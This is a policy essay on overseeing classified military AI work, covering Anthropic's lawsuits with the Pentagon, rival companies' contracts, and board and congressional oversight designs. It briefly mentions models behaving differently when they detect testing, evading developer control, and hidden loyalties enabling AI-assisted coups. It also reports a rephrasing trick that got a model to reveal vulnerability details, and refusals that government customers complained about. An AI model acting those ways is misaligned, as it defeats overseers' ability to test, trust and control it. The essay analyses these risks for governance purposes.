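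Anthropic heard only what its customers chose to report. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention complained that the public version of Claude was refusing some of its requests, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The company said government customers had only ever given it positive feedback about Claude's performance. The model may have worked well, but officers are more likely to complain when a model refuses to help than when it helps too readily. A safety team that relies on complaints would therefore hear mainly about refusals.

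Michael's sworn statements also show how the Pentagon reacted to a supplier's questions. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned the military's use of Claude in an operation. In his memo, he counted this against the company and called its attitude hostile. The court found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had wanted the military to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to either restriction. In the memo, he described this as a demand for a role in approving operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage rules.

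Asking how a customer used a product is an ordinary part of safety work, but the Pentagon treated one such question as a reason to distrust the supplier. That could discourage overseers from asking. A company could reduce the risk by agreeing in advance who may ask such questions and which official must answer them.

The case also shows, as Anthropic's governance documents do not, that the Pentagon's security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Under the agency's rules, the board's chair and the senior management official should have held Top Secret clearances. Officials probably also had to decide how to treat the Long-Term Benefit Trust's members, but neither side has disclosed the decision.

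### Comparing the two companies' accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic describe very different amounts of control:

| Question | OpenAI, according to its blog post | Anthropic, according to the district court |
|---|---|---|
| How does the Pentagon get the model? | Through the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI runs | Anthropic hands over the model |
| Can the company see users' requests? | Not stated | No |
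| Can it change the safeguards later? | Yes, by updating its classifiers | Only by supplying a new model |
| Can it stop a use it objects to? | It can end the contract; other powers are unclear | It has no technical means |
| Does the board have a role? | None stated | None stated |

OpenAI emphasized its control over the model to reassure the public and its own staff, while Anthropic emphasized its lack of control because it had to show that it could not sabotage military operations. Anthropic's account is stronger evidence because its witnesses gave it under oath and the government had a strong incentive to disprove it, whereas nobody has tested OpenAI's account in the same way.

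If OpenAI's account is accurate, the Pentagon let OpenAI have something close to the power it feared Anthropic had. A company that can update its classifiers could start blocking a type of request during an operation. The unpublished parts of the contract may limit such updates, or the Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more. OpenAI may also have less control than its post suggests.

### Where the lawsuits stand

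Hegseth labeled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California overturned one of them. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing the government's views and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also noted that officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a danger. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

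The other designation is still in force. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Neomi Rao, one of the judges in the majority, had called the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing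 because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The outcome matters to any board that wants to set conditions on military work. Anthropic argues in its petition that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That description comes from lawyers trying to reverse the ruling, but the risk is real. The Pentagon can always choose another supplier, as Lin acknowledged. If it can also label a company a security risk after a dispute over safety terms, a company that refuses to give in could lose much more than one contract.

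Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors the dispute could significantly harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections. Directors must weigh such losses when they decide whether to insist on a safety condition. Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, may find it easier to support a costly refusal.

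### Google's agreement and its employees' objections

Google also agreed to provide AI for classified military work, despite objections from its staff. In late April 2026, more than 600 employees urged the company to reject the deal, according to the blog Daily AI Bites. Another article on the blog says that many of them worked at Google DeepMind, and that the BBC saw their letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai. The blog is a weak source, and the letter's exact wording is uncertain. In 2018, a staff protest helped persuade Google to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage.

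The employees could object to the deal without access to secrets because it was publicly known. But they had no authority to block it, and once the work starts, most of them will have no way to learn whether their fears were justified. Employees of Google and OpenAI also filed a brief, in their personal capacities, supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. So staff can still argue about military work in public, but those who receive clearances will have to be much more careful about what they say.

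Less is known about Google's terms than about OpenAI's. The documents that The Intercept obtained on Google and xAI contain no section on system oversight, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may contain one. An unnamed Pentagon contractor said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*.

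### The classified test for new models

Secrecy can also affect decisions about models meant for the public. In June 2026, Trump ordered a classified cyber benchmark, a joint project of the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. According to Horizon, the NSA's director uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", the kind that developers can submit for review before release.

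The administration has kept the framework for these reviews private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its terms, based on sources and other news reports. Officials want models that are nearly ready for release, hold them in high-security facilities and keep detailed logs of who uses them. The framework also reportedly limits employees' access to their own company's model during the review. If those limits apply to the safety team, its members might be unable to investigate a warning that arrives just before release.

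The public does not know who inside a company may see the results. Managers presumably learn whether the NSA considers a model covered, since they have to decide whether to submit it. The score may be classified, and the test questions and the model's answers are even more likely to be. A voluntary review may or may not give anyone at the company a need to know this information, but the NSA could choose to brief people anyway. A review lasts at most 30 days, which is probably too short for someone to get a clearance, so a company would need to have cleared people before the review began.

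If the NSA told OpenAI's cleared head of security that a new model can break into a certain kind of military network, the Safety and Security Committee could delay the release even if its uncleared members heard only that the government had found something serious. But to decide how long the delay should last, or whether a new safeguard had fixed the problem, those members would need a cleared expert whose judgment they trusted.

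A reassuring result could be more harmful to oversight. Managers who wanted to release a model could tell the committee that the government had tested it and found no serious problem, and the committee would be unable to check what the test covered. The benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a good result would not show whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or would evade its developers' control. The committee should therefore use the government's result to supplement the company's own tests, whose results it can read in full.

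### The restriction on foreign nationals

In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) describes reports that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, prompted the order by telling the White House they had found that rephrasing a question could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities.

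Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models could find them too. Alex Stamos, who had resigned from Yahoo over its secret email scanning, organized a letter in which dozens of security executives argued that any model that can write secure code can also find vulnerabilities. They could dispute the government's judgment because the alleged flaw was public. If it had come from a classified test, most of them would not have known what it was.

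There seems to be no public account of how the order affected Anthropic's foreign employees. American export rules often treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order might have applied to them. If it did, foreign researchers on the safety team would have lost access to the models just when the company needed to examine the flaw. If a company had assigned its foreign researchers to public models so that only citizens tested classified ones, those researchers could then not lawfully have done any work on its newest models.

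## Proposals for overseeing secret AI work and the arguments about them

Nobody appears to have published a complete design for overseeing classified work at an AI company. Four proposals from 2025 come close, but each addresses a related problem: company boards in general, models used only inside a company, a government project to build advanced AI, and the use of AI to seize power. Other options have to be inferred from what defense contractors and AI companies already do.

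### Four proposals for neighboring problems

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that state corporate law require AI startups to have a board committee on AI safety. The committee would consist of three independent directors with AI safety expertise, from universities, AI labs or private companies. It would recommend a compliance framework to the full board and require periodic audits. They accept that this would cost startups money, but think the danger justifies it.

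Fan and Nguyen's proposal doesn't give the committee an explicit power to stop a model, and it doesn't address clearances. The members' expertise could make access harder, since AI researchers are less likely than retired officers to hold clearances. A state legislature couldn't solve this, since federal officials control access. It could more easily require companies to disclose whether any director oversees their classified work. The federal rule that Fan and Nguyen use as a model partly relies on disclosure, requiring listed companies to state whether they have audit, nominating and pay committees.

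*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes two bodies to oversee powerful models that a company uses for its own research and may never release. A team of technical and governance staff would test each model before internal use, apply restrictions and report to an independent board. The board would decide whether the company could use the model, who could use it and for what. It could consist of outside experts or, once models became a national security concern, officials from government agencies. The board would share test results and other safety information with cleared staff and selected agencies, which could "vet and veto" some decisions when the stakes were high.

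A company could use this structure for its own secret research before any agency is involved. Under the proposal, the overseers decide who gets access to the model, but in a Pentagon special access program (SAP), government officials decide, and the overseers themselves have to ask for access.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the American government has taken control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. A civilian-led board of technical experts would have to approve each large training run at a new scale and each specified use of a model within the project. Congress would give the board its powers by law, along with the same access to data centers, information and staff that on-site contractors have. Before each major step, technical teams would have to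 present evidence that it was safe, and the project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

Hastings-Woodhouse compares this board with three earlier bodies. In 1945 the Interim Committee advised the president on nuclear energy, and a panel of four physicists advised the committee without being full members. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, created in the late 1980s, has up to five members, who must by law be respected experts in nuclear safety. The Department of Energy must give them access to its nuclear weapons facilities and respond to their recommendations, but it can reject those recommendations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make binding decisions about civilian reactors. The proposed AGI board would have both guaranteed access and binding powers.

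The guarantee of access matters most for AI companies, because every oversight design a company can adopt by itself depends on officials agreeing to give its overseers access. Congress could reduce that dependence by requiring the Pentagon to approve, for example, two qualified members of a company's safety committee for any SAP that adapts the company's model. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't propose this requirement, but it would apply the same idea to a private contractor.

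Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought give a different reason for oversight in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, but advanced AI could do much of their work. The researchers worry about AI systems loyal to a leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and powerful capabilities that only a few people can use. They recommend auditing systems for hidden loyalties, sharing more information about what models can do, and giving several independent groups access to powerful capabilities.

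When very few people know about a secret project, hidden loyalties and exclusive access are more likely to go unnoticed. The need-to-know rule that keeps out spies also excludes people who might object. This argument is speculative, since nobody has carried out a coup with AI, and an ordinary Pentagon contract is far from one. Still, it is a reason for a few independent people to know about such a project, even if their judgment is no better than that of the officials in charge.

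### Seven designs a company could adopt

The most direct design is a committee of directors with security clearances, modeled on those at Lockheed Martin and Boeing. An AI company would add an explicit power to stop a project. Delaware law allows this power, though neither contractor's charter contains it. The committee could act on secret information, but it would depend on managers to tell it about new programs, and its members might not be able to judge a technical report.

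Cleared safety staff who report directly to the committee could supply the missing skill. Among the published proposals, the team and board that Stix and colleagues propose come closest to this. OpenAI says its cleared personnel are involved in its Pentagon work, but it hasn't described a way for them to report to its safety committee.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests powers for such staff. Any technical employee who feared an imminent danger could halt a training run through a designated colleague, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. To deter sabotage, the project could instead let employees request a pause and require a quick answer. For less urgent disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a process like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. The employee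 can stay anonymous by having a representative present the case. In a small compartment, however, colleagues could probably guess who had objected, and there might not be three independent people with access.

A notice rule would forbid managers to start a classified project before telling the board. The board can impose this rule itself, but the government would also have to agree in the contract to let at least one director receive the notice. No one seems to have published this proposal. Its closest precedent is the law that requires the Pentagon to notify Congress before starting a special access program (SAP). The notice could state only that a project exists, whether it changes a model's safeguards, and which director knows the details. If officials refused to approve any director, the company would decline the work.

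An uncleared board can also set limits in advance. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced principles that set such limits for the whole company. The principles repeat many of the prohibitions in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement and also rule out uses that evade the law or oversight. OpenAI plans to apply them through a set process whose decisions will build up a body of precedent. For secret projects, though, many of the people who need to follow a precedent may not be allowed to read it.

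Limits work better when a cleared person can check them without much interpretation. A limit such as "We will not supply unsafe models" leaves nearly everything to that person's judgment. A board could require that no custom model leave the company until a safety researcher outside the project manager's team has run the same tests on it as on the public version. The board could also set a maximum failure rate for each test.

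A cleared director or researcher would then tell the board whether the project had met those limits by signing an attestation, an unclassified statement that the required tests had taken place and the model had passed. Lockheed's committee reports and the weapons laboratories' annual assessments are partial precedents, although the assessments go to government officials who can see the secrets. The statement would not show how close the model came to failing, since failure rates of 0.1% and 4.9% would both pass under a 5% limit. If the statements are due on fixed dates, the board can treat a missing one as a reason to suspend the project. Officials might object that a missing statement reveals something secret, so the company should settle this before it signs the contract.

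A company could put its classified work into a separate subsidiary with its own cleared board and staff. This structure is modeled on foreign-ownership agreements and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. The subsidiary's directors could discuss a project freely if they all had access to it. But it would exclude the parent company's safety committee or trustees unless the parent kept some control. For instance, the parent could decide which models to license to the subsidiary and forbid it to retrain them without a safety review.

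The last option is to refuse compartmented work. A company could still supply standard models under acknowledged classified contracts. Its board could adopt this policy without clearances, but the company would lose money and influence, and a less careful supplier might take the work. The company would also need terms on compartmented work in its contracts with cloud providers and other resellers, which could otherwise supply its model to a compartmented project without telling it.

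| Design | Origin | Learns that a project exists | Gets enough information | Has the skill to judge | Can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared committee with power to stop work | Defense practice, with an added power | If managers report it | If officials approve access | Depends on the members | Yes |
| Cleared safety staff reporting to the committee | Close to Stix and colleagues; partly OpenAI's practice | If assigned to it | Usually the best informed | Yes | Through the committee |
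| Notice to the board | Inferred from Congress's notice rule | Yes | Very little | No help | Before the start |
| Limits set in advance | OpenAI's practice; inferred for an uncleared board | No | No | Needed only to write the limits | Yes, but somebody must detect a breach |
| Unclassified attestations | Inferred from defense practice | Yes, once they begin | Pass or fail | Relies on the person signing | If the board makes a pass compulsory |
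| Separate subsidiary | Defense practice | Its own board does | Its own board can | Depends on its staff | Its own board can; the parent may not |
| Refusing compartmented work | Any company's right to decline business | Not needed if managers and resellers obey | Not needed | Not needed | Before the start |

Refusal is the only single design that reliably meets all four requirements. The committee, the safety staff and the notice rule would work well together, and limits set in advance would give the rest of the board some control over decisions it can't see. This combination might add only four or five people to a project. Whether officials should admit them depends partly on what one thinks a private company is entitled to decide.

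### The case for leaving oversight to the government

In a democracy, voters choose and can remove the people who decide how to defend the country, but nobody outside an AI company votes for its directors or trustees. If they could stop a lawful intelligence program, they would exercise public power without answering to the public, and secrecy would prevent anyone from judging how they used it.

Directors would also know less than the officials they overruled. A safety committee might learn that a model makes mistakes, but not what a hostile country is planning or how many people will die if the military uses a slower method. If it withdrew the model during an operation, soldiers and civilians would bear the consequences. The Pentagon made a version of this argument in its dispute with Anthropic, and the argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic was likely to do this.

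Private vetoes could be used by a director who wanted to please foreign customers, disliked the president's party or hoped to help a rival contractor. Supporters tend to imagine a careful trustee stopping a reckless general, but Elon Musk would have the same right as Anthropic's trustees. If every supplier applied its own ethics, the country's military capabilities could depend on which company had won a contract.

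OpenAI accepts much of this case. In its principles, the company says it is "not elected" and is not the right institution to oversee the government's use of AI. It thinks decisions about force and privacy belong to governments that answer to their publics and follow the law. It also accepts that how much it can see of very sensitive work "may appropriately be limited".

Leaks are a more practical objection. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, warns that AI companies face threats from foreign states that no single company can handle. A director who also sat on other boards and traveled often would be hard to protect.

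The added risk of a leak depends heavily on the size of the project. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking something in a year. A project with 200 people has about an 18.1% chance of at least one leak, and three extra directors raise it to 18.4%. In a project with 10 people, the same three directors raise the chance from 1.0% to 1.3%, which is nearly a third higher. So security officials have a weak reason to exclude directors from a large program and a much stronger one to exclude them from a tiny compartment, where the worry about too few witnesses is also greatest.

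On this view, public institutions should oversee secret AI work. Inspectors general can demand an agency's records and investigate complaints, judges can rule on whether some programs are lawful, and Congress can refuse to fund them. If these bodies lack technical skill, the government can hire experts for them, which would improve oversight of all suppliers at once.

### How Congress learns about special access programs

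The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* (section 119 of Title 10) requires the Secretary of Defense to send Congress's defense committees a report on SAPs by March 1 each year. The report gives the total budget request for the programs. For each program in that budget, it briefly describes the work, discusses the main milestones and states the cost so far.

The Pentagon may not start a SAP until it has notified the defense committees and 30 days have passed. By law, these are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers and the two Appropriations subcommittees on defense. Members can use the 30 days to ask questions or object, but the program doesn't need their formal approval. Their main leverage is that they write the bills that authorize and fund the Pentagon.

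The secretary can leave information out of the reports if including it would harm national security, but must decide this case by case. The U.S. Code then requires the secretary to give the missing information, and the reason for withholding it, to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. With three bodies in each chamber, at most 12 members of Congress receive this information, and they can't ask most of their colleagues for help.

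This power covers what goes into the reports. As worded, it doesn't remove the duty to give notice 30 days before a program starts. A parallel section of the U.S. Code lets the administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration waive the notice and the wait as well.

A few members of Congress should therefore know about every Pentagon SAP, including unacknowledged ones, while a company's directors may never hear about a program their own employees work on. But Section 119 covers only the Department of Defense. Other laws and committees cover the intelligence agencies, which could also buy secret AI work.

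### What government overseers leave unchecked

The annual report does not include safety test results. A program that adapts an AI model could be on schedule and within budget while the model failed to follow instructions in one case out of twenty. The committees could ask for test results but would need to know which tests mattered and whether the model had behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested.

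Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that inspectors general or the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, have enough technical expertise to test how well an advanced AI project manages its risks. Congress could create a special inspector general with a specialist staff, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. This would strengthen oversight a good deal, but nothing like it exists for classified AI.

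OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), published in August, describes a smaller remedy. The company plans to give government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and product credits over a year. It will also work with them on tools for examining what officials asked an AI system, what it answered and which other tools it used. OpenAI argues that small teams using paper-era methods can't keep up with systems that work at machine speed.

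Such tools could help an inspector general find out whether an analyst relied on a wrong answer from a model. They wouldn't inform OpenAI's own overseers, because the government bodies will control the evidence and findings, and only authorized officials will see them. Under the initiative, officials might also depend on OpenAI's training and models to examine decisions that other OpenAI models had influenced, and a reviewing model could miss the same errors as the model under review. OpenAI says its tools will work with other companies' models where feasible, and an oversight body would be wise to insist on that.

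Even an expert inspector general would have little reason to enforce a company's promises. Shareholders, employees and the attorneys general who let OpenAI restructure relied on such promises, but few of them can see classified work, so someone inside the company has to check that it keeps its promises.

Overseeing the company's own product is also different from overseeing the government. A manufacturer that finds a crack in an aircraft engine may stop deliveries without claiming authority over where the air force flies. A company can likewise refuse to deliver a model that has failed its tests. OpenAI's principles allow for this. They commit the company not to deploy powerful systems "where no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use", so someone at OpenAI must decide whether such oversight is possible.

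A company's refusal may not stop a project, because the government can choose another supplier or train its own model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the executive branch compel companies to accept some contracts needed for national defense, although how far this power extends to AI is disputed. If the government does compel a company, a public official is at least responsible for overriding the company's safety objection.

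These replies are convincing when a model has faults, but much less so when a committee wants to stop a working model because it dislikes a lawful mission. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly limits the proposed board to technical safety and leaves strategy to others, but concedes that the line between the two isn't sharp. The Pentagon's request for a model that rarely refuses is a borderline case, because officials could say that how often a model refuses is the customer's choice, while safety researchers could say that refusals are part of what makes it safe. A company should decide before it bids which of its safeguards a customer may remove.

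### How cleared overseers could fail

Cleared overseers depend on the government for all their access to secret information. A director who expects to need approval for the next program therefore has a reason to avoid conflict with officials in this one. Officials could approve a more agreeable colleague next time, so they wouldn't need to threaten anyone.

The full board could reduce this pressure with a default rule, such as ordering managers to suspend work on any compartmented project that has had no approved committee member for 60 days. Officials who removed a critic would then have to approve a replacement or lose the company's help. The rule would need to be in the contract, and the Pentagon might well reject it, particularly for a system already in use.

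People who can get access quickly have often spent their careers with the customer, and may share its view that delay is the greatest danger. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests considering people who have tested defense technology, for example at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and researchers from independent AI safety organizations. A committee with both would be better than one with only former officials. Stix and colleagues' option of filling the board from government agencies raises a more serious problem in government projects, because the customer would be overseeing work it had ordered.

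More outside researchers could serve as advisers if the government changed how it vets people. Gekker and colleagues call for vetting suited to sensitive AI capabilities, mainly to protect the technology. If officials vetted safety researchers before a company needed them, a committee could choose its advisers for their skill. Under current rules, contractors can't build up a reserve of cleared people, so the government would have to run the advance vetting itself or change the rules.

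A committee that stops a project may also be unable to defend its decision, and an unexplained decision can be reversed quickly. When OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, it said only that he had not been consistently candid with the directors, though no secrecy law stopped it from saying more. Fan and Nguyen recount that nearly 670 of the company's roughly 700 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. A committee that cancelled a large Pentagon contract might be legally unable to give its reasons, while managers talked freely about the lost revenue and officials chose which facts to declassify.

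Stix and colleagues cite OpenAI's experience as a warning that an oversight board may fail if others can overrule or disband it. A company could require a two-thirds vote of its directors to reverse a safety suspension or remove a committee member during one. It could also agree with the government on a sentence the committee may always use, such as "we have suspended a classified project on safety grounds". The other directors would still have to take the committee's word for it. They would have more reason to if the committee had approved most earlier projects and included at least one AI researcher whose judgment they already trusted.
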